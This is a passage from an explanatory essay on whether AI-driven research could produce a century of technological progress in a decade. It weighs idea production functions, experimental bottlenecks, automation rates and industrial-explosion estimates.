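The two factors together give 21.5 × 28.9, or about 620. By the end of the decade, research effort is 620 times what it was at the start, and the technology level is about 3.5 times higher, as it would be after a century at 1.25%. (The general formula in their footnote has the growth of A where the growth of S belongs, and it would give only about 70. The worked figure of 620 is right.)

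Research effort wouldn't jump 21.5-fold overnight. MacAskill and Moorhouse also calculate that if it rose smoothly, it would have to roughly double every year, growing about a thousandfold over the decade.

The answer depends a good deal on λ, which nobody has measured well. The table keeps β/λ at 3.2, so that 4% growth in research effort still produces 1.25% progress.

| λ | β | Immediate jump in research effort | Growth over the next ten years | Total increase |
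|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 10-fold | 29-fold | about 290-fold |
| 0.75 | 2.4 | 21.5-fold | 29-fold | about 620-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 100-fold | 29-fold | about 2,900-fold |

Only the jump changes, because how fast research effort must grow afterwards depends only on the ratio β/λ. λ could be higher or lower for AI than for people. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Ekerdt and Wu (2024), who argue that about half of the apparent duplication among human researchers is really a fall in average ability, because the most talented people become researchers first. Copies of an AI model don't get less able as their number grows, which would bring λ closer to 1. But leading AI models make correlated errors, which suggests a lower λ.

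Patent evidence from Fort and colleagues suggests that β is lower, which would make the task easier. If β were 1.2 and λ stayed at 0.75, research effort would have to grow by only 20% a year after the jump, for a total increase of about 130-fold.

### The margin in the conservative scenario

In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, AI reaches research parity just as power shortages stop companies from scaling up training runs. Computing power for inference then doubles every year and better algorithms raise efficiency 2.5-fold a year, so AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. (A later passage in the paper gives the figure as ten billion, but the calculation uses ten million.) This much research raises the technology level about fiftyfold, which would take over 300 years at today's rate. Solving the same equation continuously instead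 of in yearly steps gives about 280 years.

This scenario doesn't need a software feedback loop, in which AI systems improve AI software and so become better at improving it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such a loop is about as likely as not to speed up AI progress, but they include it only in an aggressive scenario, where research effort keeps growing 25-fold a year. Their conservative scenario assumes that chip building and efficiency gains both slow down after parity. Research effort still grows fivefold a year in that scenario, and it only has to double each year to produce a century of progress in a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore assume less than Good did in his argument for an intelligence explosion.

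The conservative scenario still makes the demanding assumption that total computing power for inference could grow a thousandfold in the next ten years. This seems odd if power is too scarce for any company to do a larger training run. Companies can spread inference over many sites, while a training run works best with its chips close together, and newer chips do more work per watt. Even so, a thousandfold increase would take a lot of new power stations.

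The large margin also depends on λ staying at 0.75 however many researchers there are. Bloom and colleagues' figures cover a period in which the effective number of researchers rose about twentyfold, and the conservative scenario extends them to a ten-million-fold rise. With that many researchers, most of the work they can do in parallel might already be under way, and the rest might have to wait for earlier results.

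MacAskill and Moorhouse test this in a footnote, crediting the idea to Trammell. They replace the power of S with the logarithm of S, so that every tenfold increase in research effort adds the same amount to the rate of progress. They start from progress of 1.5% a year and choose the units so that extra researchers initially help as much as before. After a ten-million-fold increase in research effort, progress reaches 19.6% a year, or 13 times the starting rate. They admit that in this version "the case no longer seems clear", especially because it leaves out new ideas getting harder to find.

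The result is weaker still over the whole decade, because progress reaches 19.6% only at the end. It rises in a straight line from 1.5%, so it averages about 10.6%. This is roughly 70 years of progress in ten, which would still be an extraordinary change. In the aggressive scenario, the same formula gives about 130 years. So if the returns to extra researchers fall off this steeply, a century of progress in a decade probably requires a software feedback loop or something equally powerful.

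### What the 2026 figures suggest about the growth rate

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), gives newer estimates of the same trends. They find that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.5-fold a year and that investment in AI hardware has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. They cautiously assume that efficiency grows threefold a year. Multiplying the three gives about 11, which they round down to tenfold annual growth in AI research effort. This would be well below MacAskill and Moorhouse's 25-fold but twice the rate in MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario.

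Most of the gap comes from efficiency, where MacAskill and Moorhouse use a factor of ten and Genewein and colleagues use three. Prices seem to support the higher figure. Genewein and colleagues cite one estimate that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen 5- to 10-fold a year since 2023, and another, by Emberson and Roodman (2026), that puts the average fall at 13-fold. But prices can also fall because companies cut their profit margins or chips get cheaper. MacAskill and Moorhouse already include cheaper chips in their 2.5-fold growth of computing power, so if they take the efficiency figure from prices, they count some of that improvement twice.

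Their other reason for choosing ten is that training has become more than ten times as effective each year, through larger training runs and better algorithms. They assume this cuts the computing power needed to run a model by about the same factor, but one of their footnotes suggests a smaller effect. The computing power needed for training depends on the size of the model multiplied by the amount of data, and developers usually increase both together. A hundredfold gain in training therefore lets them reach the same ability with a model about a tenth of the size, which takes about a tenth of the computing power to run. By that reasoning, a tenfold gain in training cuts the computing power needed to run a model only about threefold, which matches the cautious estimate of Genewein and colleagues. The size of the effect isn't settled, though. The same footnote cites an experiment with a simple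 board game in which ten times as much computing power for training cut the computing power needed to run the program about fifteenfold.

If efficiency improves threefold a year and computing power grows 2.5-fold, the number of AI workers grows about eightfold a year instead of 25-fold. This weakens the aggressive scenario much more than the conservative one. Eightfold growth is still far above the doubling needed to fit a century of progress into a decade.

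Growth in investment is the trend least likely to last. A $100 billion budget that grew 2.5-fold a year would reach about $950 trillion in ten years, several times the world's annual output. Even in the conservative scenario, where computing power doubles each year, spending on inference hardware would have to rise about 18-fold over the decade if the computing power a dollar buys kept growing 1.5-fold a year. That increase is possible if AI takes over a lot of the work that companies now pay people to do, but it isn't a safe assumption.

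Genewein and colleagues calculate that even if investment stopped growing, better hardware and algorithms would cut the cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year, or about a millionfold in ten years. A job that costs $1 billion today would cost a little under $1,000. A constant research budget could therefore buy about a million times as much AI work, far more than the 2,900-fold increase needed when λ is 0.5.

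If algorithms stopped improving as well, cheaper hardware alone would give only about a 58-fold increase in ten years, which isn't enough for any row of the table. So the argument can hold as long as either algorithms keep getting more efficient or investment keeps growing quickly, but not if both trends end.

### Whether cheaper tokens count as more researchers

These trends measure the cost of running a model of a given ability, while research effort measures what AI contributes to research. If a model can't do a researcher's job, a million copies of it may not be able to either, just as a million chess beginners voting on moves wouldn't beat Kasparov. Falling prices are therefore weak evidence about how soon AI will reach research parity, but better evidence about how quickly AI research effort would grow once models are good enough to do the work.

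Even then, MacAskill and Moorhouse must assume that AI's contribution grows in line with the number of copies. They call this reasonable but say there is room for disagreement. Genewein and colleagues say it might not hold, because more advanced AI may need much more computing power and because a large part of useful work may require the most advanced models. Companies may also use much of the extra computing power for something else, such as generating training data. In cyber-defence, attackers and defenders could both use more AI as it gets cheaper, without either side gaining much.

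The price of a finished piece of research would be a better measure than the price of a token, because it includes failed attempts and the time people spend checking results. Suppose the price of a token falls by 90% in a year, but a newer model uses five times as many tokens per attempt at a problem. Each attempt then costs half as much. If a scientist has to spend a day checking every result, and that day costs more than the attempt, the price of a finished result may hardly fall. The price of reaching a fixed benchmark score is a closer substitute, but benchmark questions, unlike many research problems, are usually short and have known answers.

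Suppose that AI's contribution grew only with the square root of the number of copies, so that a hundred times as many copies did ten times as much research. In the conservative scenario, research effort would then grow about 3,200-fold over the decade instead of ten-million-fold. That would still exceed the thousandfold growth that MacAskill and Moorhouse require, but it would fall short of the 10,000-fold needed once they allow a further factor of ten for slow experiments and scarce equipment. If the number of copies grew eightfold each year, research effort would grow about 33,000-fold under the same square-root assumption, enough to meet the higher requirement.

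## The case that slow steps in research limit the speed-up

The calculations so far treat research effort as a single quantity, which assumes that enough AI researchers can make up for a shortage of anything else. Many economists who study growth doubt this. A chemist with AI help might think of a new catalyst in a minute, but someone still has to make it, heat it and wait to see whether it works. Economists call a task a weak link if it doesn't speed up and the whole process needs it.

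MacAskill and Moorhouse make a tenfold allowance for slow experiments, which uses up little of the margin in their conservative scenario. But if slow experiments put a hard limit on the speed-up, that margin would not help, because no number of AI researchers could exceed the limit.

### How one slow step limits a project

Suppose a research project takes 100 days. Researchers spend 80 of them reading, planning, calculating and writing, and the other 20 waiting for cells to grow. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, that part takes 8 days and the whole project takes 28, which is about 3.6 times faster. If AI did the first part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so faster thinking could never make it more than five times faster. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who in 1967 reasoned the same way about programs running on many processors.

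Research that takes 100 days could be done ten times faster only if the waiting took up at most 10 of those days. If the waiting took the full 10 days, everything else would have to take no time.

Slow steps limit how fast one project can go, but a field can run more projects at once. If a batch of cells takes 20 days to grow, a laboratory with a hundred incubators could grow a hundred batches in that time. More incubators don't help when each experiment depends on the result of the one before. Fifty such experiments in a row would require 1,000 days of waiting.

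*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) studies the same problem in AI systems that help build their successors. Many models of this process contain a singularity, a date at which capability becomes infinite. Ord shows that this can't happen unless the generation time, the time needed for one round of improvement, shrinks rapidly towards zero. But a century of progress in a decade requires far less than a singularity. If each round took six months and doubled what AI could do, twenty rounds would multiply it by about a million in ten years.

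### How far thinking can replace experiments

Amdahl's law takes the amount of waiting as given. In practice a researcher can sometimes think harder and run fewer experiments. Economists measure how easily one input can make up for a shortage of another by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Formally, it is the percentage by which buyers change the ratio of two inputs when the relative price changes by 1%. A standard equation combines thinking, T, and experiments, E, into effective research, R:

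R = [(1−s) × T^((σ−1)/σ) + s × E^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

T and E both start at 1, and s is the weight of experiments, roughly their share of research costs today. With σ at 0.5, the equation becomes much simpler:

R = 1 / ((1−s)/T + s/E)

If thinking and experiments have equal weights and the number of experiments stays fixed, ten times as much thinking raises effective research 1.8-fold. Even unlimited thinking would only double it, because the limit is 1 divided by the weight on experiments, or 1/0.5. If that weight is 0.2, the limit is fivefold. This is the same limit as in the 100-day project, because Amdahl's law is the same equation.

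When σ is 1 there is no ceiling, although the returns still diminish. With equal weights, a hundred times as much thinking gives ten times as much research. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, combine research tasks in this way. When σ is below 1, unlimited thinking multiplies effective research by at most (1/s)^(σ/(1−σ)):

| Weight of experiments | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
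|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3-fold | 2-fold | 8-fold |
| 20% | 2-fold | 5-fold | 125-fold |
| 5% | 3.6-fold | 20-fold | 8,000-fold |

Small differences in σ therefore determine whether slow experiments only hinder the speed-up or prevent it. If a century of progress in a decade requires a 620-fold increase in effective research, then with equal weights and σ at 0.5, laboratories would need at least 310 times as many experiments, no matter how much AI they had.

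### Weak links in models of growth

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones brought this reasoning into the study of AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In their model, production and research consist of many tasks, and machines gradually take over more of them. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti point out in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) that the model is simplified, because the modellers choose the pace of automation themselves and neither machines nor people get better at any given task.

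The model is a way to explore possibilities, not a forecast. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, growth can stay steady, even though machines end up doing nearly everything. If they take over every task in both production and research, growth can explode. Otherwise, the tasks that are hard to improve limit growth.

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies the idea to individual research fields, from cancer treatment to software design. He argues that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at those tasks, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Using his framework to estimate what better AI would do in a particular field requires numbers from that field.

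In the equation above, suppose σ is 0.5 and AI does half the tasks ten times as well as people do. Effective research then rises 1.8-fold. If AI becomes a hundred times as good as people at the same tasks, the gain rises only to 1.98-fold. If it stays ten times as good but does 80% of the tasks, the gain is 3.6-fold. Beyond a certain point, research benefits more from AI doing more kinds of tasks than from AI improving at the tasks it already does.

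### Jones and Tonetti's estimates

Jones and Tonetti quantified weak links in the American economy. To find out when machines took over each task, they first asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least a hundred essential tasks in each industry and judge, decade by decade, whether machines did them. By this count, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year. In computer and electronics manufacturing, the rate was 4.2%.

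With σ at 0.3, Jones and Tonetti calculate that at least 87% of TFP growth up to 2023 would not have happened if firms had kept improving their machines after 1950 but had never used them for a new task. Machines got much better at the tasks they already did, but most of the benefit came from using them for more tasks.

Jones and Tonetti model the future as a feedback loop in which new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They assume that new ideas get harder to find about as quickly as Bloom and colleagues estimated (λ is 1 and β is 3), and that people get 0.5% better at their tasks each year.

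In the slow version, machines keep improving at the rate seen in private business. Income growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. For the next 75 years, it makes almost no difference whether machines can eventually do every task or 3% of tasks always need people. In the fast version, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they do in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

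These figures come from a preliminary draft of March 2026 and have already changed. By July, Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post replying to a talk by Charles Jones, was citing 13% growth by 2040 for the fastest scenario.

The slow version is also closer to an explosion than it looks from its growth rates. Jones and Tonetti express the strength of the feedback loop as a single number, and growth eventually explodes if that number is above 1. It is 0.95 in the slow version and 2.06 in the fast one. By their approximate formula, the slow version would reach 1 if machines took over 1.75% of the remaining tasks each year instead of 1.7%. The explosion would still be very far off, but nobody can measure automation that precisely, especially by asking ChatGPT about the 1950s. When Jones and Tonetti halve ChatGPT's automation rate as a check, their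 estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to at least 0.1.

### What the estimates leave open about research

The slow path in Jones and Tonetti's model is partly a result of how they set it up. They trace income, whereas the speed-up in question is in technology, and their model ties the two closely because research uses a fixed share of everything the economy produces. In the model, AI therefore can't transform research sooner than it transforms construction or nursing care. With λ at 1 and β at 3, sustained technological progress runs at a third of the growth rate of research effort, so raising it from 1% to 10% a year would require output to grow by 30% a year. The argument for a century of progress in a decade assumes instead that AI research effort can multiply every year while most of the economy carries on as before.

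The value of 0.3 for σ comes mainly from studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines, so it isn't based on studies of research itself either. A review of those studies gives an average of 0.3, and two newer studies give values between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these as upper limits, because firms that replace workers with machines are partly automating new tasks, which σ doesn't include.

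The share of private business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power became vastly more abundant. If computers could easily have replaced other inputs, firms would have bought so many more of them that the share would have risen. This is good evidence about the economy as a whole, but replacing a biology experiment with a calculation may be easier or harder than replacing a shop assistant with a computer.

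Charles Jones thinks it distinctly possible that AI will raise American economic growth, which has stayed at roughly 2% a year for 150 years. But in his essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he concludes that growth won't accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, the tasks that limit overall output. In the journal version, *AI and Our Economic Future*, he writes that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but aren't 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix (a laborious calculation) almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

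Unlike waiting for cells to grow, choosing a hypothesis is slow because people do it, and a more capable AI could take it over. Today's AI seems to help less with this than with other stages of research. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, contrast strong design aids such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, with subtler tools for generating questions. Still, the argument for a century of progress in a decade concerns AI that can do a researcher's whole job, including choosing the questions, so the slow physical steps are a stronger objection to it than the difficulty of choosing hypotheses.

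Jones adds that weak links may bring AI's dangers forward even while they delay its benefits. A chain breaks if any one link does, so an attacker needs to be good at only one thing. AI that was superhuman only at programming could help someone break into the financial system or a virology laboratory.

### Getting more out of each experiment

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that abundant thinking would make each experiment more useful. AI researchers could compare thousands of designs before running an experiment, then learn more from the results. In the equation, this is equivalent to raising the number of experiments. If better planning made each experiment ten times as informative, E would rise tenfold, and the ceiling with equal weights and σ at 0.5 would rise from twofold to twentyfold.

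The possible gain from choosing experiments better depends on how many are wasted now. If one in fifty of the compounds a laboratory tests works, perfect choice could give it at most fifty times as many successes from the same number of tests, but if one in three works, the limit is three times as many. Laboratories also run some experiments because nobody can predict the outcome, and better planning would help less with those.

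MacAskill and Moorhouse also reply that simulation could replace some experiments altogether. Simulation works best where scientists already know the underlying laws well or have plenty of data. AlphaFold can often save a biologist months of laboratory work, but it learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades determining. In a field without such data, AI would first need experiments to supply it.

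MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect robots to do laboratory work. Robots could run experiments day and night, and more robots could run more experiments at once, so the number of experiments would no longer depend on how many technicians a laboratory could hire. But robots wouldn't make cells grow faster, and the number of experiments could rise only as fast as factories and builders could supply the robots and laboratories.

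These replies make it unlikely that the number of useful experiments would stay fixed, so the twofold limit is too pessimistic as a forecast. But they don't show that the number would rise 310-fold in ten years.

Data on research budgets could help show how easily thinking can replace experiments. As AI makes thinking cheaper, the ratio of spending on thinking to spending on experiments should change in proportion to the relative price of thinking raised to the power 1−σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two. If the price of thinking falls a hundredfold, for example, the ratio should fall to a tenth of its previous level if σ is 0.5, but rise tenfold if σ is 1.5. The comparison has to cover a fixed set of tasks, because spending on AI also rises when AI becomes able to do new ones. A cleaner test would be to give some laboratories far more AI and others far more equipment,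 then compare how much each group discovered.

### Whether slow fields hold back fast ones

Finally, MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that total progress is an average over many fields, so the average speed-up could be high even if fields that depend on slow or costly experiments sped up much less than the rest. If progress became twenty times faster in half of all fields and didn't change in the other half, it would be 10.5 times faster on average.

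This works if the fields can substitute for one another, so that a lot of progress in software makes up for little in materials. But many inventions need progress in both. A fusion power station, for example, needs good simulations as well as magnets and walls that survive the heat. If fields combined like the inputs in the earlier equation, with equal weights and σ at 0.5, the same speed-ups would give a total gain of only 1.9-fold.

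Which calculation is right depends partly on what people want from progress. Adding up progress across fields is reasonable if the aim is to count new ideas. But a century's worth of progress in mathematics would not satisfy someone who hopes for the next century's medicine within ten years. Rapid progress in just one field might be dangerous if it produced a new weapon.

Advances in one field can also speed up research in others. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model research as a network of these effects in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* The simplest case is a single field, AI software, with a fixed number of chips. Better software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, so research effort S grows in proportion to the technology level A. The idea production function then makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress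 accelerates only if λ/β is greater than 1. The estimate for the US economy as a whole is 0.32, which is far too low.

Progress can accelerate across several fields together even if it would slow down in each field alone. For example, if λ/β is 0.6 in both software and chip design, each field on its own would slow down. But if better software and better chips both increase the research effort available to both fields, their combined strength is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, which is above 1, so they accelerate together. Davidson and colleagues add an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In their model, growth is explosive if the technological and economic loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, AI automates all of software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and a singularity follows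 within six years.

Six years is a remarkable result from so little automation outside software, and it depends on how much advances in one field help the others. Researchers could measure this by looking for sudden advances in one field and checking whether others then sped up. AlphaFold2, the 2020 version of AlphaFold, is one such advance. Bazzichi and colleagues cite work by Hill and Stein, who found that basic research on proteins with previously unknown structures increased afterwards, relative to research on proteins whose structures biologists already knew. This shows that an advance in computing can redirect biologists' work, but it doesn't yet show that biology as a whole advances faster.

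### How fast the remaining human tasks disappear

Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if task automation advances fast enough. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes the split between the two camps largely to their views of weak links. Bayesian Investor expects economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner than Charles Jones expects.

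When AI takes over some tasks, the people who used to do them can help with the rest. Suppose AI does its share of research without limit, the number of human researchers stays the same, and people still have to do a fraction h of the tasks. The most research they can achieve together, compared with people working alone, is:

h^(−1/(1−σ))

If σ is 0.5 and people do half the tasks, the speed-up is limited to fourfold. The limit was only twofold for experiments with the same weight. It is higher for people because researchers who no longer have to write code can spend that time at the bench, while a laboratory can't turn spare thinking into more equipment.

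The formula also gives the amount of automation needed to fit a century of progress into a decade. For effective research to rise 620-fold, h would have to fall to about 4% if σ is 0.5, and to about 1% if σ is 0.3. Starting from research done entirely by people, AI would have to take over more than a quarter of the remaining tasks every year for ten years in the first case, and more than a third in the second. Jones and Tonetti estimate historical rates of 1.7% a year for private business and 4.2% for computers.

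A system that could do a scientist's whole job would take over many tasks at once, so past rates of automation may be a poor guide. Engineers usually had to design a new machine for each task. But the comparison does show how sharply automation would have to depart from those past rates for the argument to hold.

The most detailed estimate so far covers only AI research. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) examines whether progress in AI software could keep accelerating if the number of chips and human researchers stayed fixed. He finds that AI would have to improve quickly in two ways at once. It must become capable of more research tasks, or the tasks left to humans will hold up progress. It must also do more work per chip, or companies will have to spread the same chips more thinly as AI takes on more tasks.

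Tadepalli measures capability and efficiency each by its return, the number of times it doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress keeps accelerating only if both returns are above 1. For capability, he uses data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, on the length of tasks AI models can complete. His central estimate of the return is 3.45 for capability, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. In simulations that draw the uncertain inputs at random, progress keeps accelerating 49% of the time.

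On these estimates, the remaining human tasks in AI research may well disappear fast enough, and the tighter limit is how much work AI can do per chip. But the result doesn't address slow experiments, because Tadepalli counts only the computing power that runs AI researchers and leaves out the computing power their experiments need. It also doesn't apply to fields where researchers handle physical materials such as cells or metals.

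Better measurement could greatly reduce the uncertainty. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would by itself remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether AI research would keep accelerating. Existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. For other fields, Benjamin Jones proposes linking AI benchmarks to the opportunities for faster progress in each one. For instance, researchers could take a fixed list of tasks in battery research and record each year which ones laboratories still need people to do. If the list shrank by about 4% a year, that would match the path of the computer industry. To fit a century of battery research into a decade, the list would have to shrink by roughly a quarter each year, and laboratories would have to be able to test many more batteries.

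## The case that output would grow first, through automated production

In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that most of AI's effect on the world would come from doing ordinary work. They think AI would speed up science mainly by producing what laboratories need. Laboratories that test many more batteries, for example, need more buildings, instruments and electricity, and people outside research produce nearly all of these. Erdil and Barnett accept that AI able to do all research would probably add at least a few percentage points to yearly growth, but they expect the same AI to add more by doing everyone else's job, and to take over many of those jobs first.

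### How much past growth came from research

Erdil and Barnett start with American growth between 1988 and 2022, when TFP grew by 0.8% a year and labour productivity (output per hour of work) by 1.9%. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that privately funded R&D added about 0.2 percentage points a year to TFP growth. Publicly funded R&D is only a quarter of the total, but Erdil and Barnett credit it with another 0.2 points because its benefits spread more widely. On these figures, R&D produced half of TFP growth but only about a fifth of labour productivity growth. About half of labour productivity growth came from capital deepening (more machinery and buildings per worker). Better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing methods explain much of the rest.

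The figure of a fifth is probably too low, because capital deepening depends on research. If technology stood still, each extra machine per worker would add less than the one before, and firms would eventually stop buying more. New technology makes further machines worth buying. With a weight of 0.3 on capital, TFP growth of 0.4% a year eventually raises output per worker by about 0.57% a year (0.4/0.7). That is 30% of the total, so most growth still comes from other causes.

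These are shares of output growth, so they don't show that research matters little for technology. In an online discussion of *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Barnett says that R&D being less valuable doesn't make technological progress less important, since progress also relies on infrastructure, tools and the work of people outside research. He suggests comparing inputs by how much output rises when each one grows and the others stay the same.

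Erdil and Barnett put the exponent on labour at 0.6 and the exponent on R&D at probably around a fifth of that, or about 0.12. Ten times as much labour would then multiply output by four, while ten times as much R&D would multiply it by only 1.3. If R&D caused all TFP growth, as Bloom and colleagues assume, the exponent on R&D would be about 0.3, still half the exponent on labour.

But it takes far more AI to multiply all labour by ten than to multiply research by ten. Erdil and Barnett say the United States spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour. Suppose there are 20 ordinary workers for every researcher, and companies can run as many AI workers as there are researchers. If the AI workers all did research, they would double research effort and eventually raise output by about 9%. In ordinary jobs, they would add 5% to the workforce and raise output by 3%. With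 20 times as many AI workers, the gains would be 44% from research and 52% from ordinary work, and the gap would widen as more were added. On Erdil and Barnett's numbers, research is therefore the better use of AI workers while they are scarce.

Erdil and Barnett expect companies to deploy most AI outside research, because a firm that makes a discovery gets only part of the benefit. Competitors copy the idea, and customers pay less for it than it is worth to them. Private returns therefore understate what knowledge is worth, and several commenters objected that a cure for cancer or ageing would be worth far more to people than it added to output. Governments already pay for research that firms would not, and they could pay for research done by AI too. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that rivalry between states would push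 them to automate research on chips, cyber operations and weapons first, even if automating ordinary jobs did more for growth.

### Whether AI would learn other jobs before research

Erdil and Barnett also argue that research is harder to automate than it looks. O*NET, an American database of occupations, lists 14 tasks for medical scientists. By their count, abstract reasoning is enough for only six of these, and for only one of the five most important. Medical scientists also handle toxic materials, prepare tissue samples and run studies. When Erdil and Barnett had the language model GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, much of the work again required physical presence or long, complex computer use. They conclude that AI able to do a researcher's whole job could already do most other jobs.

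Their sorting is rough. For example, they count planning a study of a disease as more than abstract reasoning, although a scientist can do much of the planning at a desk. AI has also got much better at long computer tasks since they wrote. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days. But no language model can prepare a tissue sample without a robot or a technician, so the argument still holds for much of biology and materials science.

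This case is weaker for AI research, which people do almost entirely on computers. Chan and colleagues think companies may well automate this work before most other jobs, because it has many clear measures of success and because AI companies know their own work best and hold the data on it. The forum reply adds that AI researchers earn so much that replacing them would save money even if AI were expensive to run. Few regulations would prevent it, and mistakes do less harm than in surgery, since one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones.

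Erdil and Barnett answer that progress in AI software also needs experiments, which take computing power. Economists have estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If thinking and experiments in AI research were no easier to substitute for each other, Erdil and Barnett say, software improvement would stall after less than a tenfold gain in efficiency. How far more thinking alone could raise effective research depends heavily on the weight of experiments. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.7, unlimited thinking could raise it at most fivefold, but if experiments had a weight of 20%, the limit would be about 43-fold. Erdil and Barnett know of no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research.

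Even if AI research came first, other fields might not follow quickly. Chan and colleagues take the possibility of an intelligence explosion very seriously, but they say that AI that is better than people at everything might still not speed up technological progress much, because experiments, regulation and supply chains for special materials all take time.

### How output can grow fast without new technology

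In the earlier example, doubling the machines without adding workers raised output by only 23%. If machines could do the workers' jobs, factories could make the workers too. Output would then grow as fast as the whole stock of factories, robots and computers could make more of itself:

growth of K = r × p − d

Here K is the capital stock, p is its yearly output as a fraction of its value, r is the share of output that people reinvest, and d is the fraction of the stock that wears out each year. As long as robots can staff every new factory, p doesn't fall as K grows.

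Suppose the stock produces 110% of its own value each year and 10% of it wears out. If people reinvest everything, the stock grows by 110% − 10% = 100% a year, so it doubles every year and is 1,024 times as large after ten years. If they consume half of the output, it grows by 55% − 10% = 45% a year, so it doubles about every 22 months and is 41 times as large after ten years. The technology level A stays the same in both cases.

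Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how cheap AI workers would have to be for output to grow by 30% a year through automated production. If people save 20% of output, the computing power that replaces one worker can cost at most about $15,000. They roughly estimate that hardware with the computing power of a human brain would cost the same amount at 2023 prices. But nobody knows how much computing a brain does. If it does ten times as much as they assume, people would have to save everything they produced. Cheaper chips would lower the cost, but the estimate also leaves out the cost of robots.

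*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), by Binder, a researcher at Open Philanthropy's successor, Coefficient Giving, includes robots and replaces the single stock of capital with data on 402 American industries. Binder uses government tables of what each industry buys from the others and what equipment it holds to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could copy itself with 2017 production methods. Physical output would double roughly every year, or every 20 months if people reinvested only half of it. The robots are a small part of the cost. A $30,000 robot working around the clock, replacing workers who earn $30 an hour, would pay for itself in six weeks.

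*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, a more technical version by Binder, allows for construction delays and poorer ores. It gives a doubling time of nine months to 1.2 years, depending on how many hours a week factories run, or 1.2 to 2.2 years if people consume part of the output. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* lets producers change their methods, for instance by using cheaper buildings that don't last as long, and gives a doubling time of four to eight months.

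An economy couldn't start at that speed, because today's factories mostly make consumer goods and make very few robots. Binder estimates that total production would take several years to double after AGI arrived. Electricity generation would double in about four years, then again in another two. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold, and a switch to solar and nuclear power at today's costs would make the doubling time closer to two years than one.

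### Objections to rapid industrial growth

Some readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* doubted that industry could double its production of advanced chips every year, because the machines that make them are extremely complex and take a long time to build. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, but he admitted that he hadn't studied the problem in detail.

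Another reader asked who would buy a car every other day. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so a lack of customers wouldn't stop the first three doublings. After that, governments might keep building out of fear of each other. If two equal countries could both grow at Binder's rates, but one reinvested all its output and the other reinvested half, the first would have about twice the other's production after two years.

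Weak links can limit production as well as research. If people still had to do one task in 20, Binder says, output could grow 20-fold before the economy ran short of workers, because everyone could move to that task. This assumes that workers can learn the task and that robots and AI can do the other 19.

Binder also counts physical goods and does not convert them into GDP. When machines make nearly everything, goods become very cheap, and people spend more of their money on things they may still want from other people, such as childcare. GDP could therefore grow much more slowly than the production of steel or robots.

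Binder's calculation covers only what happens once AI and robots can do nearly all industrial work. He says current systems are not close to AGI, and the robots would still need better control. "No new technology" therefore means none beyond these very large advances.

### How faster technology would speed up industry

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI research to supply those advances. They say today's general-purpose robots are about as dexterous as an extremely drunk person. Controlling robots is largely a software problem, so they think a burst of AI progress would help to solve it, and mass production would then make robots cheaper. People would have to build the first good robots, with AI systems designing them and managing the work. MacAskill and Moorhouse think industrial output might double every few years, or even every few months, once robots could build robots and factories.

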